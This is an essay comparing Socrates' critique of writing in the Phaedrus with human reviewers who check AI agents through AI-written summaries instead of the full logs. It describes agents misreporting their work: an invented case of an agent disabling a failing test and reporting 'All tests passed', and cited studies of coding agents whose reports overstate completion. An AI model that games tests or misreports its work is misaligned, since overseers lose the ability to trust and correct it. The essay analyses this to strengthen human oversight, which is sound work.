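# Plato's critique of writing and human reviewers who rely on AI summaries

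## What must a person be able to do to check an AI's work?

Human review of AI makes a person responsible for what an AI system produces or does. That person checks the work and can stop or correct it. Much of this checking now relies on summaries, because AI systems produce more material than anyone can read and can also condense it. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, a dialogue from the fourth century BC, Socrates argues that people who trust written notes will stop exercising their own memory and will seem wise without being so. The same may happen to people who check AI systems by reading an AI-written summary instead of the full record. Whether it does depends on what checking requires.

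### Who the reviewers are, and why they get summaries

Here, a reviewer is a person responsible for checking an AI system's work and for stopping or correcting it. Reviewers' jobs vary widely. Raters score a model's answers, and developers train the model on those scores, so a rater's mistake can end up in the model. Other staff check the logs of AI agents, which are systems that carry out many steps (searching, editing files, running programs) with little human direction. Software developers approve code that an agent wrote. An official may sign a report that an AI system drafted from files the official never opened. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, point out that an agent's user and overseer are often the same person, who wants the task finished and is also supposed to oversee it.

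All of these people deal with a source, which is the full material that a summary covers, such as a document, a recording, or the log of an agent's actions. They often read an AI summary instead, which is a shorter account of the source written by an AI system. Sometimes that system is the one under review.

Reviewers rely on summaries because the full records are long. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) analysed 5,851 sessions in which developers worked with coding agents. The sessions with a log averaged about 65 actions, such as file edits or commands, and the full transcripts averaged about 460 entries. The agent's closing message to the developer referred to about one action in eleven. When a language model tried to reconstruct the kinds of action taken from that message alone, it recovered roughly a fifth of the log. Summaries are meant to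 leave things out, but these messages covered about the same share of the log whether or not a human later had to correct the session, so a reader cannot treat a thin report as a warning sign.

People cope with long outputs by reading selectively. *Atlas* (2026), a study of a tool for making sense of long agent runs, recruited 14 researchers who use agents in their own work. Seven had outputs too large to review completely, thirteen skimmed, and two read a run's outputs from beginning to end. The sample is small and the habits are self-reported, but the findings fit Mitchell and colleagues' account of agents producing intermediate steps faster than anyone can meaningfully review them. Some guidance for organisations makes such shortcuts part of the review process. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends giving reviewers search and summarisation tools so that they don't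 have to reconstruct an agent's trace themselves.

### An agent's log and its one-page summary

Suppose a company asks a coding agent to repair a fault in its payment software. The agent works overnight and leaves a log of several hundred pages and a one-page summary, which includes the sentence "All tests passed." A test is a small program that runs part of the software and compares the result with the correct one. The agent switched off one test that kept failing and recorded this deep in the log, so the sentence in the summary is true only of the tests that ran. The reviewer has until noon to decide whether the new code goes live.

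The case is invented, and this fault seems uncommon. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), a trial of four coding agents, screened 504 steps of work for markers that make the computer skip a test and found that the agents had added none. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) offered 14 agent configurations a shortcut that only looked like finished work, and most of them never reported the job as done after taking it.

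Other reports claim more than their records support. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) sampled 435 work reports from the same public collection of sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used. They found that 162 of the reports, or 37%, contained at least one claim that the record contradicted or did not support. These problems varied widely in seriousness, and an unsupported claim may still be true. In a separate set of 339 claims, drawn from cases where a user objected and the agent conceded, about seven in ten overstated the success of the work. In one of the other cases, which resembles the invented example, an agent ran a program that checks code for errors, kept only the line of output giving the number of files checked, and reported "All clean." A later run found a formatting error and showed that the same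 line can appear alongside error messages.

The mistakes also tend to overstate what the agent finished. *AgentSWE* (2026) compared agents' final reports with the logs and found nine that the logs contradicted, all of which claimed completion. The logs contradicted none of the 21 reports in which an agent admitted partial completion or failure. If that pattern holds more widely, a reviewer has the most reason to open the log when an agent reports completion, even though that is when checking feels least necessary.

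### Three conditions for catching an error

The reviewer first needs to see the log entry showing that the test was switched off. Linking to the entry at the foot of the summary is not enough if the reviewer never opens the link. A reviewer who reads only the one-page summary cannot catch the problem, however careful or expert they are.

The reviewer then has to examine the evidence, reading the entry to judge whether it supports the claim that all tests passed. Attention lapses easily over hundreds of pages. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports that people working from a long display of an agent's steps missed small but important errors.

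Last, the reviewer has to know enough to recognise the entry as wrong. Someone who has never written software might read the line, take it for routine housekeeping and move on. Knowing the vocabulary is not enough, because even an accurate report of passing tests can mislead a person who does not know how much such a result proves. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers, most of them at one large technology company, and describe a habit of treating test results as guarantees that code is correct. *FeatureArc* (2026) gives a reason to doubt the habit. In that benchmark, agents add features to a program in stages, and the researchers keep a set of tests hidden from them. Agents finished 73.8% of the stages with their own tests passing. Only 52.7% of those stages also passed the hidden tests, against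 50.4% of all stages, so a pass on the agent's own tests barely raised the chance of a pass on the hidden ones. Tests that a company wrote beforehand, as in the payment example, are presumably more informative, but a reviewer still has to know which kind the summary refers to.

The chance of catching an error is the product of three probabilities:

P(catch) = P(evidence reaches the reviewer) × P(reviewer examines it, once it has arrived) × P(reviewer recognises the error, having examined it)

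If the three chances were 0.5, 0.7 and 0.8 (figures invented for illustration), the reviewer would catch a fault with probability 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.28. Out of 100 faulty runs, the evidence would reach the reviewer in 50. The reviewer would examine it in 35 of those and recognise the fault in 28. The other 72 faults would go through, although none of the three figures looks alarming by itself. The formula does not require the steps to be independent, because each later probability already assumes that the earlier steps succeeded.

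With these numbers, even perfect attention and perfect knowledge would raise the product only to 0.5, because half of the evidence never reaches the reviewer. A summary can also raise one factor while lowering another. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a good summary points to the right pages of the log and so raises the first chance from 0.5 to 0.8, but its reassuring tone lowers the second from 0.7 to 0.4. The product then falls from 0.28 to 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.256. If the second chance fell only to 0.6, the product would rise to 0.384. Whether summaries help reviewers therefore depends on the sizes of these effects, which have to be measured. Socrates' worry applies mainly to the third factor, the reader's knowledge, which would decline slowly over years without practice.

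### Terms for the ways checking goes wrong

Cognitive offloading means using something outside the head, such as a shopping list or a device, to reduce the mental work of a task. A reviewer who relies on a summary to keep track of what an agent did overnight is offloading. This isn't wrong in itself, but it becomes a problem if the reviewer hands over the work that kept them able to judge what the agent did.

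Automation complacency is monitoring an automated system less because it usually works. After forty accurate summaries in a row, the reviewer stops opening the log. Automation bias is following an automated recommendation instead of finding and weighing the evidence oneself. A reviewer with this bias might see in the log that the agent switched off a test, but approve the code anyway because the summary ends with "ready for release." In practice the two overlap, since a person who defers to a system also tends to stop checking it.

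The catch rate is how often the reviewer gets the right answer or spots the error when the AI is wrong. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, write this as Pr(H = 1 | A = 0), where H is 1 if the human answer is right and A is 0 if the AI's answer is wrong. Their committees of three people, working without AI help, were right on 62.5% of 3,957 questions relevant to AI safety, but on only 36.7% of those that the AI model Sonnet got wrong, perhaps because questions that are hard for a model are often hard for people too. A reviewer's overall accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how many of the AI's errors that reviewer would correct, and an organisation that tracks only overall accuracy can miss a fall in the catch rate, which is the figure that matters for safety.

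Unaided ability is how well a person does a task without AI help. A reviewer with low unaided ability may still have a high catch rate with a good error-finding tool, for as long as the tool works. Whether the low ability matters then depends on how often the tool fails and whether it tends to miss the same errors that the system under review makes.

### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act asks

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems. These are AI used in certain regulated products (Annex I) or for listed sensitive purposes, such as remote biometric identification (Annex III). Article 14 would cover the coding agent in the example only if its use placed it in one of these groups.

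The first duty falls on the provider, the company that puts the system on the market. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. It must also supply the system in a form that enables the overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do the following:

- understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies and malfunctions;
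- remain aware of automation bias, which the article describes as a possible tendency of "automatically relying or over-relying" on the system's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure.

Most of this concerns the second and third conditions, examining and recognising. For the first, the article requires suitable interface tools but does not specify how much of the source an overseer must see, or whether a summary is enough. Requiring awareness of automation bias is also a modest demand, since a reviewer can define the term correctly and still not open the log. The article is stricter about remote biometric identification, where the organisation using the system may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it.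 However, EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum.

As of December 2026, these duties do not yet apply. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. The text on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, sets new dates of 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for the regulated products in Annex I. The stated reasons are late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025), updated on 21 October 2026, one harmonised standard, on quality management, has been published since the postponement, and the rest are still in development. High-risk systems already on the market when the rules take effect will be covered only if their design changes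 significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if it doesn't.

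## What exactly does Socrates say against writing?

Article 14 depends on overseers who know enough to interpret an AI system's output. In the *Phaedrus*, Socrates worries that people who rely on writing only seem to know. The best-known part of his case is an Egyptian myth, which Fortune (2026) retold in September to comment on AI writing. After the myth, which takes up about a page, Socrates raises further objections, then describes a proper use for written notes and a better way to learn.

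### The speech under the cloak

Plato's *Phaedrus* opens with Socrates meeting Phaedrus by chance. Phaedrus, who loves speeches, has spent the morning with the speechwriter Lysias and is going for a walk outside the walls of Athens. Lysias has written a speech arguing that a boy does better to give his favours to a man who is not in love with him. Socrates wants to hear it. Phaedrus protests that he could never recite it from memory and offers "a careful summary of its general sense" instead (228d). (The translation is Alexander Nehamas and Paul Woodruff's. Numbers like 228d refer to the pages of a sixteenth-century edition, and most translations print them in the margin.) Socrates asks what Phaedrus is holding under his cloak, which is the speech itself, and says he won't let Phaedrus practise on him while Lysias is, in effect, present. They sit down by a stream and Phaedrus reads it aloud.

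Socrates could have had a spoken summary, but he asks for the written source. This is evidence against the view that he distrusts writing as such, as is his later remark that speaking and writing are shameful only when people do them badly (258d). At 274b he asks Phaedrus what makes a piece of writing good or inept, and he begins his answer with the story of Theuth.

### Theuth and Thamus

Theuth, an Egyptian god, has invented number and calculation, geometry, astronomy, checkers, dice and writing (274c-d). He brings his inventions to Thamus, the king of all Egypt, and urges him to spread them among the people. Thamus asks what each one is good for, praises some of what he hears and criticises the rest. Theuth promises that writing will make the Egyptians wiser and improve their memory, and calls it "a potion for memory and for wisdom" (274e).

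Thamus replies that one person can invent an art, but it takes another to judge how it will help or harm its users, and that Theuth's affection for writing has led him to describe its effects as the opposite of what they are (274e-275a). Thamus predicts that people who learn to write will trust marks outside themselves, stop practising their memory and grow forgetful. He tells Theuth, "You have not discovered a potion for remembering, but for reminding" (275a). Students will hear many things without proper teaching and think they know a great deal when they mostly know nothing, and they will be hard to get along with (275b). In Reginald Hackforth's harsher translation, excerpted as *Plato on Writing* (1952), such people are full of "the conceit of wisdom" and a burden to everyone else.

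In his remark about inventors, Thamus charges that Theuth lacks the skill to judge writing and is partial to it. Both charges are reasons to discount Theuth's promise, but neither shows that it is false. Socrates makes a similar point a few lines later, when Phaedrus complains that he makes up stories from Egypt whenever he likes. Socrates answers that people in earlier times were content to listen to an oak or a stone as long as it told the truth, and that Phaedrus should ask whether the king is right instead of worrying about where the story comes from (275b-c). By that standard, Thamus needs an argument about writing, whatever Theuth's motives are. The story also isn't evidence that writing makes people forgetful, since Plato probably invented it, according to Nehamas and Woodruff.

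### Six objections

Phaedrus agrees with the king, and Socrates then adds his own objections. In the list below, the first three are the king's and the last three are Socrates'.

1. Memory weakens through disuse (275a). People who can look a thing up stop exercising the ability to bring it to mind.
2. Writing supplies reminders, which are not the same as memory (275a). Plato has a word for each. *Mneme* is memory, which a person draws on from within. *Hypomnesis* is a reminder, an outside prompt that helps someone who already knows the matter.
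3. Readers come to seem wise without being so (275a-b). They take in many statements that nobody has taught them to understand, and they mistake this for knowledge.
4. A text cannot answer questions (275d). Socrates compares it to a painting, in which the figures look alive but keep silent when someone speaks to them. A reader who wants to learn more gets the same words again. (Chatbots do reply, though whether that meets the complaint is a separate question.)
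5. A text reaches every reader alike (275e). A teacher can choose pupils and fit the explanation to each of them, while a scroll passes to people who understand it and to people who have no business with it.
6. A text needs its author's defence (275e). When someone attacks it unfairly, it takes the author, whom Socrates calls its father, to come to its aid.

Memory loss, the first objection, would presumably take years of disuse, whereas a reader could acquire false confidence, the third, in an afternoon. Even a reader with a good memory can be falsely confident. Phaedrus made Lysias repeat the speech over and over, then took the scroll and studied it all morning, and Socrates suspects that he knows it by heart (228a-b). Yet Phaedrus still thinks the speech is superb, and Socrates has to point out that Lysias never says what love is.

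Some of Socrates' complaints also apply to speech. He ranks the recitations of rhapsodes, the professional reciters of Homer, with written works because rhapsodes deliver them without questioning or explanation, only to produce conviction (277e-278a). He therefore objects to accounts that nobody can question, whether spoken or written.

### Notes for people who already know

Socrates first concedes a use for writing in the middle of his attack. He says that anyone who expects a written manual to pass on an art is naive, because written words can only "remind those who already know what the writing is about" (275c-d). Earlier in the dialogue, he and Phaedrus agree that a man who has picked up some treatments from a book is not a doctor (268c). But a doctor who has treated fevers for twenty years might read one line in an old casebook and recall the whole case.

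He returns to the point twice. At 276d he describes a man who knows what is just and good and who writes for his own amusement, storing up reminders for his forgetful old age and for anyone who wants to follow in his footsteps. Phaedrus calls this the noblest kind of amusement, and Socrates agrees. At 278a Socrates repeats that written works at their best serve as reminders to those who know. The two passages do not quite match, because the writer's followers are presumably still learning, and at 276d notes seem to have some use for them too.

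Socrates also sets terms on which a writer escapes blame. A lawmaker who thinks his document contains clear and lasting knowledge deserves reproach, even if the crowd praises it (277d-e). But Socrates sends a message to Lysias, Homer and the lawgiver Solon that they deserve the name of philosopher if they wrote with knowledge of the truth, can defend their work in speech when challenged, and can themselves argue that the writing is worth little (278b-d).

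### Dialectic, the alternative

Socrates prefers dialectic to writing. In dialectic, people learn and test claims by question and answer with someone who can defend them. He introduces it as "a discourse that is written down, with knowledge, in the soul of the listener" (276a), then compares writing and dialectic to two ways of growing plants (276b). For the festival of Adonis, Greeks grew plants quickly in pots, and a farmer might enjoy watching such a pot bear fruit within seven days. But he would sow the seed he cared about in the right season and be content to wait seven months. A wise person treats writing like the pots and keeps serious effort for dialectic, planting knowledge in a suitable pupil, who can later plant it in others (276c-277a).

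To teach by dialectic, the teacher must know the truth about the subject, define each thing in it and divide it into kinds until no further division is possible. The teacher must also understand the different types of soul and give simple speeches to simple souls and complex speeches to complex ones (277b-c). Dialectic avoids the faults that Socrates finds in texts because the pupil can ask questions, the teacher decides whom to teach, and both learn to defend what they say. Questioning will also usually reveal when a pupil has only picked up phrases and merely appears wise.

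The drawback of dialectic is that it needs a teacher who knows the subject, a suitable pupil and plenty of time. Socrates does not say what people should do when no such teacher is available, or when there is more to know than anyone could learn by conversation.

### The memory argument, step by step

Thamus' forecast about memory can stand as a chain of premises and conclusions:

1. People who learn to write will rely on written marks for things they would otherwise have to remember.
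2. People who rely on written marks stop practising their memory.
3. An ability weakens when people stop practising it.
4. So writing weakens the memory of those who learn it.
5. Written marks supply only reminders, which help people who already know the matter.
6. So writing does not replace the memory that it weakens.
7. So writing leaves its users worse off.

Thamus states the first two premises outright. The third is an ordinary assumption he needs to get from lack of practice to forgetfulness. All three are claims about how people behave, so observation could confirm or refute them. The second may well be only partly true, because someone who writes down debts can still learn poems by heart.

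Step 7 follows only if people still need the ability they have lost and do not put the effort they save into something better. Thamus mentions neither premise. Suppose a merchant used to remember what every customer owed and now keeps a ledger. His memory for debts gets worse, but this does him no harm as long as the ledger is at hand and correct. It could harm him a good deal if the ledger burns, or if a clerk enters a wrong figure and he no longer remembers enough to notice. But he may also have used the time he saved to find out which customers are likely to pay. In that case he could be a better merchant with a worse memory, and Thamus would have to show that the loss outweighs the gain.

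Plato gives some support to the first hidden premise. If written words only remind those who know, a reader needs knowledge to use them, and notes are of little help to someone who has lost that knowledge. The passage gives no such support to the second premise, because Socrates never asks what else people might do with the effort.

Much also depends on what "memory" means. Charles Griswold, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Plato on Rhetoric and Poetry* (2003), connects the passage with *anamnesis*, or recollection (249c), the process in which question and answer bring out knowledge latent in the soul. He considers interference with this process a very important part of the case against writing. On that reading, the ability at risk is closer to working a matter out for oneself than to recalling a list of debts. It is much easier to believe that people will always need this ability,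 but harder to believe that writing things down weakens it, because a person can keep notes of the facts and still do the reasoning.

### Remedy, poison and the literate soul

One of the objections Griswold lists goes a little beyond Socrates' words. He writes that a text tends to replace the reader's own open-minded inquiry with the author's authority. This is a natural addition, since Socrates does speak of misplaced trust in writing. Even a reader with an excellent memory could defer to an author in this way.

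The French philosopher Jacques Derrida focused on the Greek word *pharmakon*, which Nehamas and Woodruff translate as "potion", Hackforth as "recipe", and Harold North Fowler, in his 1914 *Phaedrus*, as "elixir". It can mean a remedy or a poison, and also a charm, a pigment or a cosmetic. In "Plato's Pharmacy" (1968), Derrida argued that Plato could not keep the good and bad senses apart. Theuth offers writing as a remedy, and Thamus treats the same *pharmakon* as a danger. Deconstruction in Music, a website that applies Derrida's ideas, describes the opposite change in the *Phaedo*, Plato's account of Socrates' death, where the hemlock starts as a poison and comes to help the soul. Tampoia's *Bi-medial Plato, Derrida's pharmakon* quotes Derrida's remark that only "a blind or grossly insensitive reading" could spread the rumour that Plato merely condemned writing.

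Derrida more radically challenged the line between memory and reminder. Plato, he argued, dreams of a memory that works without signs. But memory already depends on signs, according to the same website's account of his argument, so the outside aid is at work inside the mind from the start. Urbonienė (2009), in *Jacques Derrida's Interpretation of Pharmakon*, places this among several oppositions that he found in the word, including speech and writing, and interior and exterior. If Derrida is right, the contrast in the second objection is no longer sharp. The first objection still holds, because a merchant who can name a debt without opening the ledger can do something that a forgetful merchant cannot, whether or not both of them think in signs.

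Hatab (2007), in *Writing Knowledge in the Soul*, points out that Socrates describes the best knowledge as "written" in the soul, which would be strange if speech were the ideal. Hatab concludes that Plato is defending a "literate soul", a mind formed by reading and writing, against both oral performance, which can sweep an audience along, and texts that circulate among readers who are not fit for them. Even Socrates' method of defining things and dividing them into kinds looks to Hatab like a literate skill. A fixed text lets a reader go back, compare passages and notice contradictions, which is hard to do during a recitation.

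This bears on the second hidden premise. If literacy made Greek philosophy possible, at least some people used writing for something better than the memorising it replaced, and Thamus left a large benefit out of his forecast. Hatab's evidence is indirect, though, because he argues from the kinds of thinking that arose as literacy spread, when much else in Greek life was also changing.

### Is the passage a warning against new technology?

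In *Phaedrus' Exam*, Clements (2022) doubts that Plato simply takes King Thamus's side. Earlier in the dialogue, Socrates compares the soul to a charioteer with two horses, one white and obedient, the other black and unruly. Clements casts Theuth as the black horse, who supplies drive, and Thamus as the white one, who supplies restraint. On this reading, the story is an exam for the student, who has to weigh the two and steer between them. This fits the detail that Thamus had much to say both for and against each invention. It fits less well with the lines after the story, where Phaedrus declares the king correct and Socrates builds his next point on the king's verdict (275c).

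*Plato's Prescription* (Sutherland, 2023) reports that some media theorists trace the distant origins of their field to the passage. In the late 2000s and early 2010s, according to Griffith Review's *Gutenberg babble*, internet enthusiasts liked to use the passage to portray Socrates as a critic of new technology who had defeated himself, since his students wrote his arguments down and passed them around.

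In *new chapter on the Phaedrus, new media technologies, analogies for AI*, a message to a scholars' mailing list about a longer article, Charles Ess (2026) objects to treating the story as an example of moral panic, meaning exaggerated public alarm. He says the story has been used this way since about 2012 and calls this use "deeply mistaken". On his reading, Plato wants people to understand the strengths and limits of both speech and writing so that they can use the two together in the search for wisdom. Socrates allows people to keep notes for old age, which is good evidence for this reading, since someone in a panic about writing would hardly recommend that. But Ess's reading doesn't remove the warning, because the king predicts harm at 275a and Socrates never withdraws the prediction.

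### Why did Plato write it down?

The enthusiasts' joke points to a real puzzle, because Plato wrote a book in which Socrates admires the man who thinks no written work has ever been worth serious attention (277e). Griswold reports in his Stanford Encyclopedia entry that scholars still dispute whether the criticism applies to Plato's own dialogues. Plato never speaks in his own voice in them, so the opinion may belong only to his character. Still, Griswold finds it hard to believe that the criticisms had no influence on the dialogue form.

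Hatab's practical explanation is that Plato may have meant the dialogues for the Academy, his school, where students recited, read and discussed them. A teacher there could answer questions about a text and defend it, and the text would stay among suitable readers, so the last three objections would be much weaker. Hatab also cites the Seventh Letter, which is attributed to Plato, though scholars dispute who wrote it. Its author says that real knowledge flashes up in the soul after long discussion between teacher and student, and that neither spoken nor written words can fully convey it.

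This explanation does not cover people who have since read the *Phaedrus* without a teacher. Many of them learned its arguments from the page, which counts against the claim that writing can only remind those who already know. John Cooper, in his introduction to the Nehamas and Woodruff translation, suggests how this might be possible. He identifies knowledge with an endless capacity to explain and reinterpret itself in response to every challenge, which no text has. But a dialogue can lead readers to keep finding further layers of meaning, so reading one may be a good way to work towards knowledge. On this view, a text can do more than remind if its readers supply the questions a teacher would have asked.

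## Does the argument against writing apply to AI summaries?

King Thamus predicted that writing would make people forgetful and make them seem wiser than they were. Writing spread anyway, and few people today would give it up. If Thamus was wrong, people who worry about AI summaries may be making the same mistake.

Even if Plato was wrong about writing, later critics could be right about another technology, as Michael Sacasas points out in *Re-sourcing the Mind*, an essay on language models. Sacasas also quotes the media critic Neil Postman, who thought Thamus was right that writing harms memory and wrong only in failing to imagine its benefits. Postman called the harm "demonstrable," but research on literacy supports that claim less than he supposed.

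### What literacy research found

Twentieth-century scholars credited writing with even more than the god Theuth had promised. *Unpackaging literacy* (Scribner and Cole, 1978) summarises the main claims. In 1963, Eric Havelock argued that alphabetic writing and the spread of literacy after Homer changed the basic forms of human memory. In 1958, Walter Ong traced a new kind of intellectual inquiry to the printing press.

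The psychologists Sylvia Scribner and Michael Cole found these ideas intriguing but doubted that they revealed much about individual minds. Havelock and Ong drew on the history of whole cultures, and a culture can change greatly without its members' memories getting better or worse. People may also have needed writing to invent a way of thinking that a teacher can now pass on in conversation. Thamus's forecast was about the people who learn to write, so the history of cultures can neither confirm nor refute it.

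Comparing individuals is difficult too, because most people learn to read at school, where they also learn many other things. In the 1960s the psychologist Patricia Greenfield found that schoolchildren in Senegal sorted pictures more flexibly than children who had never been to school, and explained their choices better. She credited written language, but anything else that happens in a classroom could have been the cause.

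*Literacy without Schooling* (Scribner and Cole, 1978), which opens with Socrates' warning, reports on tests of more than 700 adults among the Vai, a people of north-west Liberia. The Vai made it possible to separate the effects of literacy from those of schooling. About 150 years before the study, they had invented their own script, in which each character stands for a syllable. Friends and relatives taught it to one another without schools, and between 20 and 25% of Vai men could use it. Others could read some Arabic, mostly for the Qur'an, and a small group had learned English at school. Adults who had been to school scored better on sorting and reasoning, but those who could read the Vai script did no better on these tasks than people who could not read at all.

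Scribner and Cole then watched what people used the script for and built new tests around that. Vai literates wrote and received between one and forty letters a month, so the researchers taught people a simple board game and asked them to explain it, without the board, to someone who had never seen it. Vai literates gave far more information than non-literates and nearly always began by saying what sort of game it was, much as Vai letters begin with their subject. The script has no spaces between words, and its readers sound out syllables until they recognize a word. Experienced readers were better than everyone else at understanding sentences played one syllable at a time, but they had no advantage when they heard whole words.

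The memory tests in *Unpackaging literacy* bear most directly on Thamus' forecast. In one, people recalled a list in order as it grew by one word per trial, up to 16 words. Students from English schools did best, followed by people literate in Arabic, who did better than both Vai-script readers and non-literates. The Arabic literates had begun their studies by memorizing passages of the Qur'an, which is a similar exercise. But they did no better or worse than the other groups at retelling a story, and the groups did not differ significantly when people could recall a list in any order.

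Later work has also not shown a general loss of memory. In *Literacy improves short-term serial recall of spoken verbal but not visuospatial items*, Smalle, Szmalec and colleagues compared 20 literate and 20 illiterate adults. The literate group was better at repeating a sequence immediately, and both groups retained sequences equally well over the longer term. The samples are small, but the results go against Thamus' forecast that writing would weaken memory.

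These studies do not settle the matter. The king's argument depends on people who write no longer exercising their memories, but the literate Vai had hardly stopped doing so, since they used writing for letters and records and still did most of their business by speaking. People with good memories may also have been more likely to learn the script, which would hide any loss caused by writing. And the tests measured how well people could memorise something new. Someone can keep that ability and still know far fewer things by heart because they no longer need to learn them.

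The findings do support one of Thamus' premises, that practice maintains an ability, but they suggest that the effects of practice are narrow. According to *Setting Up Shop and the Early Use of Ethnographic Psychology*, a history by the Laboratory of Comparative Human Cognition, where the Vai research was based, literacy had the clearest effects on tests that most resembled how people actually used the script. If lack of practice causes equally narrow losses, a reviewer who reads only summaries has little reason to fear for their memory in general, but may become worse at finding faults in a log.

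### Otto's notebook

Thamus also assumes that people lose whatever knowledge they store in writing instead of in memory. *The Extended Mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998) argues for a view on which they may still have it.

Andy Clark and David Chalmers give the example of Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he learns in a notebook he always carries. He hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, looks up the museum's address in his notebook and walks to 53rd Street. Inga hears about the same exhibition, remembers the address and also walks there. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before she recalled the address. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto also believed it before he opened the notebook, because the entry does for him what memory does for her. They see no reason why a process that would count as thinking inside the head should not count when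 part of it happens outside.

Clark and Chalmers answer the obvious objections by pointing out that Inga's memory has similar weaknesses. Someone could steal or alter Otto's notebook, but a surgeon could also tamper with Inga's brain. Otto can't consult his notes in the shower, just as Inga can't consult her memory while she is asleep. On this view, the merchant who keeps his debts in a ledger has a memory that is partly on paper, and it is misleading to call him forgetful.

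Not every written record qualifies. Clark and Chalmers list four features that make Otto's case a clear one:

1. He rarely acts without consulting the notebook when it is relevant.
2. He can get at the information without difficulty.
3. He automatically endorses what he finds there.
4. He consciously endorsed it at some time in the past, and it is in the notebook for that reason.

They are unsure whether belief requires the fourth feature, but they consider the other three crucial.

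Clark has since extended the argument to AI. In *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025), he writes that it is basic human nature to build "hybrid thinking systems" from brains and outside resources, and that recognising this should change how people think about AI's threats and promises. He does not recommend using AI carelessly, and *Doom Researching* (2026) credits him with the idea of "extended cognitive hygiene", meaning habits that keep delegated thinking from degrading a person's own. The paper contrasts a researcher who has AI look up a reference, but still does the judging, with one who has AI summarise a body of literature instead of reading it.

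A reviewer who consults a summary of every run could easily have the first two features. The fourth is missing, because the reviewer never saw the facts before the AI system wrote them down. The third, automatic endorsement, is the most problematic. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, observe that Otto does not fact-check his notebook, whereas people should not automatically endorse what a language model tells them. They conclude that a model used well is "consulted, not extended." A reviewer who did endorse every summary automatically would be closer to having an extended mind, but would also clearly show automation bias. *Why we believe chatbots* defines trust in a chatbot as a willingness to accept and act on its output without independent verification, but organisations appoint reviewers to do that verification.

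Even if the summary did count as part of the reviewer's mind, it would be no safer to rely on, because the theory describes where a person's beliefs are located and doesn't guarantee that they are true. Clark and Chalmers imagine a Twin Otto who once wrote down 51st Street by mistake. He believes the museum is on 51st Street, and he goes to the wrong place. Similarly, a reviewer whose extended mind contained the sentence "All tests passed" would hold a misleading belief and approve the code.

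A defender of the theory could reply that people rely on one another in the same way. Clark and Chalmers accept that a spouse, a secretary or an accountant might hold some of a person's beliefs, given enough trust. But an auditor cannot count an accountant's beliefs as their own while auditing that accountant's books. Margondai and colleagues prefer the term "AI extenders", from José Hernández-Orallo and Karina Vold, which applies even if users do not automatically endorse the output. One risk of such extenders is that the ability they extend will atrophy, as Thamus warned memory would with writing.

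### A reviewer's own notes and an AI summary

If the reviewer of the payment software had read the whole log and written a page of notes, the notes might look much like the agent's one-page summary, but they would have come from the reviewer's own reading.

| | Reviewer's own notes | Agent's summary |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote it? | The reviewer | The AI system |
| Who chose what to leave out? | The reviewer, after reading the log | The AI system, before the reviewer had read anything |
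| Did the reader ever know the source? | Yes, though some of it may have faded | Usually not |
| Is the writer under review? | No | Yes |

Authorship matters if writing is itself a way of thinking. Sacasas argues that people shape their thoughts as they search for words. If so, writing the notes helps the reviewer understand the log. Margondai and colleagues similarly contrast AI with earlier tools, which took over storage and calculation but left people to compose their own thoughts. They call this a hypothesis with limited support so far, and they weigh it against the record of older tools. Reviews of 79 and 54 classroom studies, for example, found that calculators improved students' skills.

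Omissions are easier to handle in one's own notes, because the reviewer has seen what is missing, once judged it unimportant, and may remember enough to go back. A reviewer who reads only the agent's summary cannot tell whether it left out something that mattered, such as the switched-off test. Deciding which of several hundred pages matter is also a large part of a reviewer's judgement, and the agent has already made that decision in writing the summary.

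Plato's distinction between memory and reminder applies most directly here because writing can remind readers only of what they already knew. "Test off, ask why" is a reminder to the person who wrote it after reading the log. The agent's summary can't remind the reviewer of a log the reviewer has never seen. It is closer to testimony, a report that one accepts or rejects based on how much one trusts whoever gave it. The summary can still remind an experienced reviewer of general knowledge, and a mention of currency conversion might bring to mind a fault from last year. That is useful and may prompt a good question, but it cannot supply the facts of this run.

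People are often right to accept testimony, especially when the witness is reliable and has no stake in the matter. An agent reporting on its own work is a poor candidate for that trust. One early objection to the extended mind, which *Shifting boundaries, extended minds* attributes to the philosopher Kim Sterelny, was that an enemy could slip false entries into Otto's notebook. Clark and Chalmers can answer that the possibility of tampering does not disqualify the notebook, any more than the possibility of brain surgery disqualifies Inga's memory. That is a fair answer for Otto, who writes the entries himself, but every entry in an agent's summary comes from the system whose work is under review. The entries can mislead without any intent to deceive, and when researchers have caught such reports contradicting the logs, the reports have tended to overstate what the agent finished. Thamus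 told Theuth that an inventor is a poor judge of his own invention, a remark that applies better to an agent's account of its work than to writing.

An organisation can have a different AI system write the summary. The system under review then no longer summarises its own work, but the reviewer still hasn't seen the log and has no part in deciding what to leave out.

### Is a chatbot's reply enough?

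Socrates complained that a text gives the same words again when questioned. A reviewer can ask an AI summariser what it left out, and it will answer. Several philosophers have concluded that Socrates would have been pleased. In *Socrates Would’ve Absolutely Adored ChatGPT* (2026), on the American Philosophical Association's blog, Ivan Restović says that we finally have writing that can answer back. His praise is ironic, since he adds that the robot will tell you whatever you want to hear.

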